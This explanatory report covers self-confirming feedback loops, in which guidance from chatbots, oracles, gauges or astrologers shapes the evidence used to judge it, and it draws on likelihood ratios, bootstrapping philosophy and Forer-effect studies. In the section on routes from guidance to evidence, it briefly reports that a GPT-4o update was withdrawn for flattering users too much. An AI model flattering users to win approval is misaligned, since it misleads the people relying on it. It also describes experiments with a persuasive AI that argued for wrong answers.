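# Self-confirming feedback loops: when a source's guidance shapes the evidence used to judge it

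## What a self-confirming loop is

A self-confirming feedback loop is a cycle in which a source's guidance influences the evidence people later use to judge whether the source is reliable. The source may be a diviner, a human adviser, a dating site, a news feed or a chatbot. Someone follows the guidance, sees how things turn out, and decides from this whether to keep trusting the source. If the guidance has affected the outcome, or how the person sees it, a favourable judgement may reveal very little about the source. The general idea of a feedback loop owes much to cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems that took shape in the mid-twentieth century. Trilling (2024), in *Communicative Feedback Loops in the Digital Society*, uses the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's 1956 definition, "parts joined so that each affects the other". In a self-confirming loop, the parts are a source's guidance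 and a person's grounds for trusting it.

Suppose a woman has come to dread going to work. She asks a chatbot what to do, and it suggests that she raise the problem with her manager and drafts an opening sentence. The conversation goes all right, and over the next two weeks she dreads work less. She concludes that the advice was right. When she quarrels with her sister a month later, she asks the chatbot first, with less hesitation than she had the last time.

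Her conclusion is natural, but bad spells at work often pass by themselves, and doing anything about a problem can bring relief. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested a similar consultation in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. They had 2,302 UK residents talk for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, then one of the most popular chatbot models. Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly assigned control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. When asked whether the advice had made them feel better, the two groups gave indistinguishable ratings. In both groups, people who had acted on a suggestion rated its value about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who had not. Participants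 therefore couldn't use feeling better to distinguish help with a serious problem from a pleasant chat, though the advice wasn't necessarily bad, since both groups used the same model and reported on their own feelings.

The last step of the cycle, renewed trust, may need even less than a good fortnight. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationship questions with a chatbot on five consecutive days. From one session to the next, participants rated the chatbot as more competent and useful and said they were readier to take its advice, whether or not it had any personal information about them. Their ratings of how appropriate its replies were stayed flat. The increases were small, and some participants may simply have learned to ask better questions. Still, trust grew without any outside measure of whether the advice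 was good.

In this report, the *source* is whatever gives the *guidance*, which may be an answer, a prediction, a rating or a recommendation. The *verdict* is the user's later judgement of whether the guidance was right. An *independent check* is a test whose result the guidance could not have influenced and which could have gone against the source. The woman's fortnight meets neither condition very well. In a *randomised experiment*, chance decides who receives which guidance, so any later difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the guidance. In a *blind test*, the people who produce or judge the answers do not know which result would favour the source.

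### What a satisfied verdict is worth

An experience supports a source only if it is more probable when the source is reliable than when it is not. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the experience if the source is reliable, divided by its probability if the source is unreliable. If the ratio is 1, the experience is not evidence either way, however vivid it was. Arbital's *Likelihood ratio*, an entry on a website that explains mathematics, uses a murder as an example. If Professor Plum would have used a knife with probability 25% and Mrs White with probability 5%, then finding a knife favours Plum by a ratio of 5. Multiplying the prior odds by the ratio gives the updated odds.

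Suppose that clients of some source say "it was right for me" 90% of the time if the source is reliable and 85% of the time if it is not. The second figure is high because people tend to be satisfied for reasons unrelated to the quality of the guidance. Each satisfied verdict then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06. A person who starts at even odds (a probability of 50%) and hears ten satisfied verdicts out of ten multiplies the odds by this ratio ten times. The odds rise to only about 1.77 to 1, a probability of 64%.

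A client who has never thought about the 85% may suppose that an unreliable source would be right, and so satisfy people, about half the time. Each verdict then has a ratio of 0.90/0.50, or 1.8, and ten of them bring the odds to about 357 to 1, a probability of 99.7%. Both people have heard the same ten verdicts and multiplied correctly. They differ only in how often they think an unreliable source would please its clients.

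| Clients an unreliable source would satisfy | Likelihood ratio of one satisfied verdict | Belief in the source after ten, from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.80 | 99.7% |
| 70% | 1.29 | 92.5% |
| 85% | 1.06 | 64% |
| 90% | 1.00 | 50% |

The calculation is also valid only if the ten verdicts are independent. If the clients are friends who persuaded each other that they were satisfied, even 64% is too high.

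Psychological experiments suggest that people make the client's mistake. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), a review of these experiments, describes a tendency called pseudodiagnosticity, in which people ask how well an observation fits their hypothesis and neglect how well it would fit if the hypothesis were false. In the client's case, this means considering the 90% and ignoring the 85%. Nickerson points out that a person who considers only the first number can't tell whether the observation is evidence.

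### Four routes from guidance to evidence

In a self-confirming loop the guidance itself helps to raise that neglected second figure. It can do so by four routes.

Guidance may change *the outcome*. For instance, when the dating site OkCupid told badly matched pairs that they were a good match, they exchanged more messages, as a working formula would predict for a good match.

A source's guidance may instead change *the user's judgement* without changing the outcome. A house buyer looks up an online valuation, then walks round the house and makes her own estimate, which is close to the website's. She treats the agreement as evidence that the website is accurate, although seeing its valuation first pulled her estimate towards that figure.

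Guidance can also determine which cases people see. An employer who interviews only the applicants that a piece of software recommends will learn how only those applicants perform, so if the software rejected better people, there will be no record of the error.

Finally, guidance can shape *the next version of the source*. Developers of a recommender system or chatbot collect users' reactions to its output and train its successor on them. Training on approval makes a source better at winning approval, but not necessarily more accurate. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much.

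These routes overlap with a more technical classification by Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023). *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* covers automated decisions such as lending and hiring, and distinguishes five loops by the part of the system that a decision feeds back into. In an outcome loop, a lender who predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. An individual loop changes the person, as when recommended news shifts a reader's opinions. A sampling loop changes who uses the system. For example, speech recognition that works poorly for non-native speakers drives them away, so it no longer receives their complaints. A feature loop changes what the system records about people, such as how long they watch a video, because that depends on what the system offered them. In a model loop, the decision determines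 which data the next round of training can use. The outcome and individual loops correspond closely to the routes through outcome and judgement. Sampling and feature loops both restrict which cases are noticed, and the model loop affects the next version of the system, often through such restricted cases.

Pagan and colleagues checked their classification against 24 research papers, and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) restates it with 27. The five types cover the examples in that literature, but there may be other types, and there may also be routes beyond the four. The classification shows that influencing an outcome creates a loop only if someone uses that outcome again. If the lender's higher rate pushes a borrower into default and nobody consults the default afterwards, the borrower has been harmed but there is no loop. In a self-confirming loop, someone reuses the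 outcome by counting it in the source's favour.

Evidence for one link in a loop is not enough to show that the whole loop exists. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) make this point about recommender systems in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*. They ask whether what users engage with, what the system shows them and what they think each affect the next. They found some evidence for every link, though the effects are often small or depend on the setting. Because different studies had measured the three things in different ways, the links could not simply be joined to demonstrate the full loop.

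A self-confirming loop can persist without escalating. Trust in the source can stay steady as long as people keep judging it favourably for reasons that have little to do with its reliability. Trilling describes both reinforcing loops, in which a change leads to more of the same, and self-regulating ones, such as a thermostat, or a reader who tires of a monotonous feed and goes elsewhere. Even reinforcing effects usually level off, because attitudes can become only so extreme and a day has only so many hours.

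Two user habits help keep the loop closed. One is treating relief, or a sense of having been understood, as a sign that the guidance was right. Such feelings are common after both good and bad guidance, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. The other is explaining failures away, as when Zande users of the poison oracle in central Africa blamed a wrong answer on bad poison. In the earlier example, 10% of a reliable source's clients complain and 15% of an unreliable one's do, so a complaint has a likelihood ratio of 0.10/0.15, or two thirds, and it takes about seven satisfied verdicts to offset it. If nine clients are satisfied and one complains, someone who explains away the complaint discards the most informative of the ten verdicts. With the complaint counted, a person who started at even odds would put the probability that the source is reliable at 53%.

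### Confirmation bias and the self-fulfilling prophecy

Both habits resemble confirmation bias, which Nickerson defines as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways partial to a belief one already holds. Nickerson quotes Francis Bacon, who complained in 1620 that believers in astrology and omens "mark the events where they are fulfilled" and pass over the failures. Confirmation bias lies in the person, so an impartial judge would avoid it by counting the failures along with the successes. But if the same judge were the employer, with files only on the applicants whom the software let through, impartiality would not supply the missing files. An unbiased user can therefore be caught in a loop too, though bias makes it harder to escape.

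The other close relative is the self-fulfilling prophecy, which the sociologist Robert Merton gave its name and standard definition in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). It begins with a false view of a situation, which leads people to behave in a new way that makes the view come true. Merton's example is an imaginary bank in 1932. The bank is solvent, but a rumour spreads that it is not, depositors hurry to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin it. Merton called the result a "reign of error", in which the prophet will "cite the actual course of events as proof" of having been right all along.

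Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, makes the definition stricter by adding a condition that Merton left implicit. Someone must act on a belief and thereby make it true, and at least some of those involved must get the causal order wrong, thinking that the belief merely reflected the facts. For example, a teacher who expects great things of a pupil teaches that pupil better, the pupil does well, and both attribute the result to talent. Biggs's test is to ask what would have happened under a different belief. If the pupil would have done poorly had the teacher thought them mediocre, the expectation caused the success. The mistake is understandable because beliefs often do follow the facts, since some pupils are talented and some banks are insolvent.

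Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy is the purest form of a self-confirming loop that works through the outcome. On the other routes, the guidance does not have to come true. For example, the house's worth does not change when the buyer sees the valuation. Merton's definition also requires the initial belief to be false, which a self-confirming loop does not.

### Loops around good sources

A self-confirming loop can form around an excellent source as easily as around a worthless one. Suppose the rumour about the bank had come from an analyst who had studied the accounts and correctly found it insolvent. The depositors would still have run, and the bank would still have closed. Anyone who judged the analyst to be right because the bank closed would be correct, but the bank would also have closed if the analyst had been guessing. People who rely on the source therefore can't tell from the closure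 whether it is any good.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, measured a loss of this kind directly. Students answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an AI model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The fifth measured how far students would still follow it. When students never learned the correct answers, the model that had always been right persuaded them 90% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded them 89% of the time. Nearly all the students held the model's answer after these conversations, so as far as they could tell, it had just been right again.

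A later experiment in the same study randomly assigned students to see or not see the correct answer after each conversation. The correct answer was an independent check because the adviser could not alter it. When students saw it, the reliable adviser persuaded 67% of them on the last question and the unreliable one persuaded 21%. When they did not, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference small enough to be chance. These percentages are lower overall because each student had already answered the last question correctly and with great confidence. Knowing the subject protected many students against a particular false claim, but it did not help them learn from the adviser's record. Jones and colleagues also note that people mostly consult such systems about things they do not already know.

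## Why a source cannot be checked against its own word

One way to test a source's reliability is to check how often it has been right. This requires another way to find out the truth on each occasion, and sometimes there is none. Philosophers have studied this problem mainly for the senses. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, imagines checking someone's belief that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. If the question is whether human eyesight can be trusted at all, going to look assumes the answer. Asking a third person to look or using a camera doesn't help, because someone still has to see the bird or the photographs. Alston also considers a science of ecology so exact that it could place the goldfinch at the window by calculation, as astronomers worked out where Neptune was before they had seen it, but the calculation would still start from things people had observed.

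Alston calls this *epistemic circularity*. Suppose someone compiles a long list of correctly sighted goldfinches and trees to show that eyesight is reliable. She relies on eyesight every time she marks an entry as correct. Her argument is not circular in the ordinary sense, because its conclusion, "eyesight is reliable", is not one of its premises. But it can't rationally persuade someone who really doubts eyesight, since he would doubt the entries too.

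### The driver and the fuel gauge

The best-known version of the problem comes from the philosopher Jonathan Vogel, who in 2000 described a driver called Roxanne. As Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, retells the example, she has never checked whether her car's fuel gauge works and has no reason to believe either that it does or that it doesn't. In fact it works well. One day she looks at it and reasons as follows:

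1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full.
3. So this time the reading matches what is in the tank.

The next day the gauge reads "half", so she believes the tank is half full and notes another match. After many days she has a perfect record of matches and concludes that the gauge is reliable, though she has never put a dipstick in the tank. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning *bootstrapping*, after the idea of lifting oneself by one's own bootstraps.

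The conclusion is absurd, but it is hard to say which step is wrong. The driver can see what the gauge reads. The match follows from the first two statements, and generalising from a long unbroken record is normally good practice. The remaining step is from the gauge's reading to a belief about the tank. Vogel used the example against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. The gauge does work, so reading it is a reliable process, and on this theory the driver is justified in believing that the tank is full even though she has no idea whether the gauge works. *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* sets out a common version of the theory that also requires her to have no evidence against the belief. She meets this requirement because she has never looked for such evidence.

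Titelbaum points out that she doesn't need the long record. If she knew that the gauge was either always right or always wrong, she could prove that it is always right with a single glance and the same three steps.

In 2002 Stewart Cohen argued that the problem extends beyond reliabilism to any theory on which a source can give people knowledge before they have any reason to think it reliable. Cohen called this the problem of *easy knowledge*, and it can arise without a track record. In one of Cohen's examples, a father wants to buy a red table for his son, who worries that the table in the shop is white with a red light shining on it. The father answers that the table looks red, so it is red, so it isn't a white table under a red light. If looking at the table is enough to know its colour, he seems to have settled the matter by deduction. But he hasn't checked for a red light, and a white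 table under one would have led him to the same answer.

The likelihood ratio from the previous section shows the driver's mistake. She found that the gauge matched her belief about the tank, but she had taken that belief from the gauge, so a faulty gauge was as certain to match it as a working one. The ratio is 1 divided by 1, and it is still 1 after a thousand repetitions. A match between the gauge and the tank itself would have been good evidence that the gauge worked, because a faulty gauge would often fail to match.

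If she uses a dipstick instead, a working gauge might agree with it 95% of the time and a faulty gauge 30% of the time. One agreement then has a ratio of 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2, and three in a row would raise her confidence in the gauge from 50% to 97%. Most people who rely on a source are somewhere between these two cases. The house buyer who saw an online valuation before making her own estimate relied partly on her own information and partly on the website's. The middle row of the table shows a similar mixture for the driver. Each day she has a 10% chance of using the dipstick and otherwise copies the gauge, and afterwards she remembers only that her estimate agreed with the gauge.

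| How the driver learns what is in the tank | Likelihood ratio of one agreement | Belief in the gauge after ten, from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Always from the gauge | 1.00 | 50% |
| From the gauge 90% of the time, otherwise from the dipstick | 1.07 | 66% |
| Always from the dipstick | 3.17 | 99.999% |

The readings may also contain a little evidence about the gauge's reliability. A needle that still pointed to "full" after 400 miles would be suspicious even without a dipstick to check it against. Titelbaum removes such clues by having the driver's brother use or refill the car every day, so that no pattern of readings would be odd. Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, allows for similar evidence in a case where a person tests his colour vision by looking at coloured cards and noting each time that the card is the colour it looks. The cards could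 have seemed to keep changing colour, which would have warned him of a problem. The fact that they didn't counts slightly in favour of his eyesight, although a person to whom red things always looked green would get no warning either.

### Where the reasoning fails

Titelbaum's diagnosis starts from an old idea, going back through Karl Popper to Francis Bacon, that an investigation can support a claim only if it could also have undermined it. Titelbaum calls an investigation that breaks this rule a *no-lose investigation* and defines it by three conditions. The investigator starts with no justification for believing the claim. She knows she will end with no justification for believing the opposite. She also knows that if the claim is true, she will end up justified in believing it.

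Titelbaum illustrates this with a king who has heard a rumour that a visiting jester is a great seducer. The king orders the jester to tell stories of his conquests, which must be true if he is a seducer and convincingly invented if he isn't. Even if every story the king hears is true, he learns nothing about the rumour, because he arranged to hear such stories in either case. Similarly, before the driver turns the key, she doesn't know what the gauge will read, but she knows she will record a match.

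For degrees of belief, this rule follows from probability theory. A person's confidence before a test must equal the average of the confidence she could have afterwards, weighted by how likely each result is. A driver who is 50% confident in her gauge should expect a 62.5% chance that the dipstick will agree with it, which would raise her confidence to 76%, and a 37.5% chance that it will disagree, which would lower her confidence to about 7%. The weighted average is 50%, the same as her starting confidence. If no result could lower her confidence, no result could raise it either, because the average would then exceed 50%.

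Vogel had already considered this diagnosis and doubted it. A person who asks himself whether he is conscious can get only one answer, yet he surely knows that he is conscious. Titelbaum replies that nobody begins that inquiry without already having grounds for the answer, so the first condition fails. But the driver is supposed to gain grounds that she lacked. This reply seems right, but on Titelbaum's account, a theory of knowledge that avoids both scepticism and no-lose investigations must give up one of two popular ideas. One is *closure*, the principle that whatever follows from justified beliefs is itself justified. The other is *externalism*, the view that facts a person has no way of detecting, such as the soundness of her gauge, can make her beliefs justified.

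According to Melchior, Jonathan Weisberg calls this sort of diagnosis "no risk, no gain". Weisberg proposed a different one, the *no-feedback* principle, which concerns reasoning that goes from some evidence to an intermediate conclusion, and from there to a final one. In Cohen's simplified statement, if the evidence does not support the final conclusion by itself, the intermediate conclusion can't be used to support it. For the driver, the evidence is that the needle points to "full", the intermediate conclusion is that the tank is full, and the final conclusion is that the gauge is reliable. The needle pointing to "full" does not by itself support the conclusion that the gauge is reliable, so by the principle she can't use her belief about the tank to support it.

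Weisberg wanted a principle that would also apply to people who already have good reason to trust a source. In one of Weisberg's examples, Starla knows that the *Times* is reliable. She reads the first sentence in today's paper, believes it, notes that the paper got it right, and becomes slightly more confident about the second sentence. She isn't entitled to even this small increase. If she were, she could go from thinking the paper reliable to thinking it almost infallible just by reading it. Cohen agrees but thinks the reason is simpler. Starla already expected the first sentence to be true, whatever it said, and has learned only what it said.

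Cohen also objects to the principle itself. Applied strictly, it allows the driver to believe that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, but not that the reading matches the tank, which amounts to the same thing. Weisberg could avoid this by limiting the principle to generalisations from past cases. But suppose an infallible oracle tells the driver that if her gauge is ever right ten times running, it is reliable. After ten "matches", the limited principle would allow her to deduce that the gauge is reliable, because she isn't generalising. This deduction is as absurd as the generalisation, so the fault must lie before the final step, at the point where she first counts a match. The no-lose diagnosis and the likelihood calculation both locate it there, because the match was certain.

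Other philosophers think that the no-feedback principle forbids too much. Douven and Kelp, in *Proper bootstrapping*, reject Weisberg's blanket ban and argue that fairly modest restrictions are enough to block the driver's reasoning. Melchior lists them with Titelbaum among the defenders of "no risk, no gain", which suggests the relevant kind of restriction. A gauge's own readings can help to test it, provided that they could have counted against it. Suppose only the driver uses the car, and she notices that the needle falls by about a quarter of a tank every hundred miles. An erratic fall would have given her reason to distrust the gauge, so the steady fall is evidence in its favour. But it is evidence against only some faults. A gauge that always read an eighth of a tank too high would fall just as steadily, so the likelihood ratio for that fault is still about 1.

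James van Cleve went further in defending bootstrapping. According to Titelbaum, van Cleve argued in 2003 that any theory that rules it out will lead to scepticism, so we may have to permit it if we are to know anything. In the fuel gauge case, there seems to be little reason to permit it. Cohen objects that a test of a person's eyesight can't confirm anything if he can know beforehand that it will favour his eyesight, and the same is true of the driver's test of her gauge. She also doesn't need bootstrapping, since she can use a dipstick. Van Cleve's argument is much stronger where no such independent check exists.

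### Perception and memory

When the driver checks her gauge with a dipstick, she relies on her eyes to read it, and on her memory if she compares the result with yesterday's. Any check of her eyes will sooner or later use her eyes or another of her senses. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* extends the point to introspection, memory and reasoning. We cannot show that any of these is reliable without at some stage using premises that come from it. A diary, for instance, can correct a particular memory, but its reader must remember what the words mean. Alston calls a source *basic* if every otherwise convincing argument for its reliability uses premises drawn from that source.

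A ban on all circular support would therefore rule out far more than the driver's reasoning. Cohen describes a conflict between two plausible demands. It seems that people need a reason to think perception reliable before they trust it. But whether human senses work is a fact about the world, so it also seems that people must trust perception before they can get that reason. If both demands hold, nobody is justified in believing anything they see, and checking the dipstick would be no better than trusting the gauge.

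Alston responds that the circle does less harm than it appears to. Suppose that people are justified in believing what they see as long as they have no reason for doubt, and that they needn't first show that sight is reliable. Then each sighting of a goldfinch is a justified belief, and a long record of them can justify the belief that sight is reliable. But nobody can show that every belief used along the way is also justified. Anyone who tries will eventually have to use the reliability of sight as a premise, which makes the argument circular in the ordinary sense. Alston compares this to tying something down with a rope, which can be done securely even though one cannot also tie down that rope, the rope that holds it, and so on.

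Alston's argument depends on its initial supposition, which he defends only as a possibility. A believer in crystal balls could make the same supposition about whatever appears in the ball, and compile a record as impressive as the one for eyesight. If the ball were in fact a source of justified beliefs, Alston's reasoning would protect it from the charge of circularity, but it would not help anyone find out whether the ball was such a source.

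The usual reply is to treat basic faculties differently from particular sources. In Crispin Wright's version, as Titelbaum describes it, people are entitled to rely on perception without evidence that it is reliable, but they need such evidence to rely on a fuel gauge. This removes the conflict, and it also stops people from bootstrapping their way to trust in their senses, since they were entitled to that trust from the start. A driver can easily get evidence about the gauge by using a dipstick, comparing the gauge with the meter on the petrol pump, or running out of fuel. People also need evidence to rely on diviners, dating sites and chatbots, though some of the guidance these sources give is much harder to check than the level of a tank.

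This reply is contested, partly because the entitlement seems to have no basis. Cohen tries to supply one. If it is reasonable to infer "the card is red" from "the card looks red", then it is also reasonable to do so as a supposition, before seeing the card. Someone who supposes that the card looks red and infers that it is red can conclude, with his eyes still shut, that if it looks red then it is red. The same goes for every other colour. He therefore has some justification for trusting his colour vision before the test begins, and he learns only the cards' colours by looking at them. This explains why the test is useless. But it also means that he can have reason to believe something about how the world happens to be without examining the world, and Cohen concedes that this has an air of "pulling the rabbit out of the hat".

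Philosophers also disagree about which practices deserve such special treatment. Alston later argued, in *Perceiving God*, that people who seem to perceive God are often justified in beliefs based on those experiences. One premise was that if it is practically rational to form beliefs in a certain way, it is rational to suppose that way is reliable. Turri, in *Practical and Epistemic Justification in Perceiving God*, rejects Alston's argument for that premise and argues that the main argument fails without it. The dispute matters for other sources too. A community may have good practical reasons to keep consulting an oracle, for example because its verdicts settle quarrels, but these reasons are not evidence that the verdicts are true.

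It is also not always clear whether a source is basic, because this depends on how broadly one describes it. Nothing outside sense perception as a whole can check it, but one person can check his colour vision by asking other people what colour the cards are or by using an instrument. *Method Coherence and Epistemic Circularity* adds a condition to reliabilism based on such cross-checks. Under this condition, a reliable method justifies a person's beliefs only if she has appropriately tested it against her other methods. The driver hasn't tested her gauge this way, so the condition excludes her conclusion without any special exemption for perception.

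Cross-checks of this kind also show that a check can be epistemically circular without being bootstrapping. A straight stick looks bent when half of it is under water, and a hand run along it finds that it is straight. Touch is a form of perception, so this is perception checking perception, but the hand could have disagreed with the eye. Similarly, a second person who goes to the window to check for Alston's goldfinch may see an empty branch. The track-record argument in *Why Worry About Epistemic Circularity?* is closer to the driver's. It begins with a list of beliefs that a person formed through perceptual experience, adds that they are true, and concludes that the experiences were accurate. If the person's only grounds for calling the beliefs true are those same experiences, no belief on the list could have counted against the experiences. One can reject that argument, and the driver's,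 while accepting the second look at the goldfinch.

This won't satisfy a determined sceptic. If all the senses were wrong in one consistent way, touch would still agree with sight and one observer with another, so their agreement is no evidence against that possibility (its likelihood ratio is 1). But the driver only wants to know whether her gauge works, and she can assume that her eyes work either way. That assumption lets her learn something from the dipstick, whereas if she also assumed that the gauge works, she would have nothing left to test.

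## When feeling understood is taken as proof

A description of a man's character may match what he knows about himself, yet match what everyone else knows about themselves just as well. His agreement with it may therefore be a weaker check than it seems, even though he knew himself long before he read the description, while the driver who has never tested her fuel gauge has nothing of her own to compare it with.

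In the 1940s, a night-club graphologist, who claimed to read character from handwriting, told the psychologist Bertram Forer that clients' confirmation of the readings proved the method was scientific. Forer replied that a psychologist could do equally well blindfolded. *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949) describes a classroom experiment that supported this claim.

Forer told an introductory psychology class about his Diagnostic Interest Blank, a questionnaire on topics such as hobbies, reading and secret hopes, and the students asked to take it. A week after 39 of them had filled it in, each received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. Every sketch consisted of the same 13 statements, most of them from a newsstand astrology book. The students read, for example, that they were self-critical, had a great deal of unused capacity and sometimes doubted whether they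 had made the right decision. Forer used a quiz planned for that day as an excuse to seat them two places apart, so that nobody saw a neighbour's sketch.

The students then rated, from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect), how well the questionnaire revealed personality and how well the sketch revealed their own basic characteristics. Both ratings averaged about 4.3, and 34 of the 39 students gave the sketch a 4 or a 5. When Forer asked who thought the test had done a good job, nearly every hand went up. He then read out the first statement and asked who had something similar. Every hand went up, and the class burst out laughing. At least a third of the students asked for copies to try on their friends.

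### Why a good fit can be poor evidence

The students may have been right about themselves. Of the 39, 38 agreed that they tended to be self-critical, and probably most of them were. *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985), a review of the experiments that followed Forer's, points out that people accept many such statements because they are true. The students' mistake was to take the description's accuracy as proof that the questionnaire worked. Forer used the term *personal validation* for testing a description by asking the person described.

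The students had little evidence that the test worked. Suppose a perfect test calls people self-critical only if they are, and a worthless test hands out descriptions at random. If 38 people in 39 are self-critical, the worthless test will still be right about 97% of the time when it calls someone self-critical. The likelihood ratio for a correct description is therefore 1/0.97, or about 1.03. Ten correct statements, each true of just as many people, would raise a student's confidence in the test from 50% to only about 56%.

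The least popular statement in the sketch, that some of the reader's aspirations were unrealistic, would have been a better test. Only 12 students accepted it. If they were right, a worthless test would be correct for about 31% of the people it described this way, and a test that is always right would be about 3.3 times as likely to be correct. One such success is stronger evidence than ten successes with safe statements, because a worthless test would usually have failed.

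Among Forer's students, those who accepted more of the sketch's statements rated the sketch higher, but they did not rate the questionnaire higher. One student accepted only five of the thirteen statements and gave the sketch a 2, but gave the questionnaire a 4. Forer concluded that once a sketch matched a student's view of himself to some minimum degree, the student approved of the test as a whole.

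Some students later forgot how impressed they had been. Three weeks after the experiment, when they knew how the class had voted, Forer asked the 32 who were present to write down their ratings from memory. Eight of the 16 who had given the sketch a perfect 5 remembered a lower rating, and nobody in the group remembered a higher rating than they had given. Forer attributed this to wounded self-esteem. Whatever the cause, those eight had lost evidence of how easily a description could win them over.

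### What makes a description seem to fit

Psychologists call this the *Forer effect* or the *Barnum effect*, after the circus owner P. T. Barnum, who aimed to have a little something for everybody. It is stronger when people believe a description is about them in particular. Dickson and Kelly describe a 1972 experiment in which Snyder and Larson gave students the same kind of general sketch, but told some that it had been written for them and others that it was true of people in general. Students who thought it was personal found it more accurate. Several later experiments had the same result, while two showed no significant difference.

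In almost every experiment that compared the two, people accepted favourable descriptions of themselves more readily than unfavourable ones. Vanity may not be the only reason, since making a favourable statement unfavourable can also change how many people it is true of.

The authority of the person giving the description matters less than one might expect. In one comparison, sketches from inexperienced students received a mean rating of 4.05 and sketches from a psychologist 4.38, which the experimenters regarded as equal acceptance. Whether the sketch was handwritten or printed by a computer also made no significant difference. However, people accepted criticism more readily from someone of high status.

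People can notice that a personality sketch is generic if someone asks them. When Greene asked students in 1977 whether a sketch described them uniquely, they said it was accurate but would fit their classmates equally well. Harris and Greene later compared generic sketches with students' real results from the California Psychological Inventory, a standard personality questionnaire. The students rated the generic sketches as more accurate but less individual. A practitioner who relies on clients' praise is therefore likely to learn to be vague, and Dickson and Kelly warn that this can happen to honest clinicians. Developers who train chatbots on users' ratings have a similar problem.

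A description can also change the self-knowledge that people check it against. In a 1974 experiment, Delaney and Woodyard gave people an astrological profile that described them as either high or low in dominance and in liking for change, then had them fill in a personality questionnaire. Those whose profile had called them high in these traits rated themselves higher. The experiment didn't establish whether they also behaved differently. But anyone who had then compared the two would have found that they agreed, partly because the profile had influenced the answers.

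### Astrologers without their clients

A test can exclude the client's feelings by asking practitioners to match descriptions to people they haven't met. The physicist Shawn Carlson tested astrologers this way in an experiment that *Nature* published in 1985. Because astrologers had complained that scientists tested a caricature of their work, respected astrologers helped design the experiment, as *Double-Blind Test of Astrology* (Carlson, 1983) explains. They predicted that their colleagues would be right at least half the time.

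Each astrologer received a volunteer's natal chart, which shows the positions of the planets at the time and place of birth, and three CPI profiles. One profile was the volunteer's and the other two came from other volunteers chosen at random, so guessing would be right a third of the time. The astrologers wanted birth times accurate to within 15 minutes, and volunteers had to document theirs. Code numbers replaced the volunteers' names, and a professor kept the list matching names to numbers, so neither Carlson nor the astrologers knew whose chart was whose.

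The astrologers returned choices for 116 charts and picked the right profile for 40 of them, or 34%. This result is about 280 times more probable if they were guessing than if they had the 50% success rate their advisers had predicted. When an astrologer thought a profile fitted a chart especially well, it was no more likely to be the right one.

Carlson also tested whether volunteers could recognise themselves in descriptions that astrologers had written from their charts. Each volunteer tried to pick out his or her own from a set of three, and only 28 of 83 succeeded, again about a third. Carlson did not count this against astrology, because the volunteers had also failed to recognise their own CPI profiles. Of those who tried, 45% picked their own profile, but 42% of a control group picked that same profile from the same three, none of which was theirs. The profiles were graphs of 18 scores,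 which may have been hard to read, but the result still gives little reason to trust people's sense of which description fits them, even when one of the descriptions is based on their own answers.

The astrologers' descriptions had separate sections on personality, relationships, education, career and the volunteer's current situation. Carlson found that volunteers who preferred one description overall nearly always preferred all its sections, and he discarded the section ratings because they might not be independent. A client who counts five accurate sections as five successes may have had only one favourable impression.

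Ertel (2009), in *Appraisal of Shawn Carlson's Renowned Astrology Tests*, disputed Carlson's conclusion. Ertel counted the astrologers' first and second choices together, and these included the right profile for 86 charts, compared with 77 expected by chance. Guessing would do at least this well about 5% of the time. The astrologers had also rated every profile from 1 to 10, and they tended to rate the right ones slightly higher. Ertel thought these results made Carlson's verdict untenable, but not that they verified astrology. McRitchie (2010) went further in *Support for astrology from the 1985 Carlson double-blind study*.

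Ertel was right that the experiment was too small to rule out a slight ability. If the astrologers could pick the right profile 40% of the time, Carlson's result would still be about half as probable as if they were guessing. Ertel also had reasonable complaints about the design. For instance, Carlson hid the volunteers' sex to avoid giving clues, but a CPI profile is hard to interpret without it.

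But the evidence for even a slight ability is weak. Nearly all the extra successes were second choices. Real skill should show in the first choices, but the astrologers got 40 of those right, when guessing would give about 39. Of the 19 profiles they rated 9 or 10, only five were right. Ertel treated the ratings as a replication of the choices, but both came from the same astrologers judging the same charts. Critics of astrology generally respond to such findings by asking for independent replications. Dean, in *Meta-analyses of nearly 300 empirical studies*, warns that differences in sample size and in the reliability of measurements can produce apparent effects "out of nothing".

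Replications have not supported the astrologers. In 1990, McGrew and McFall asked six astrologers to match 23 people to their charts, and the astrologers did no better than chance. *Does astrology work?* (Greenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested 152 astrologers on whole charts, after astrologers had objected to an earlier study that used only sun signs. These astrologers also did no better than chance.

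### Why the feeling persuades

People have good reason to pay some attention to the feeling that something fits. Nobody has time to investigate every question fully, so people need a way to decide when to stop. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021) that we stop inquiring when a matter feels clear. Understanding usually brings that feeling, so when something seems clear, we assume we have understood it.

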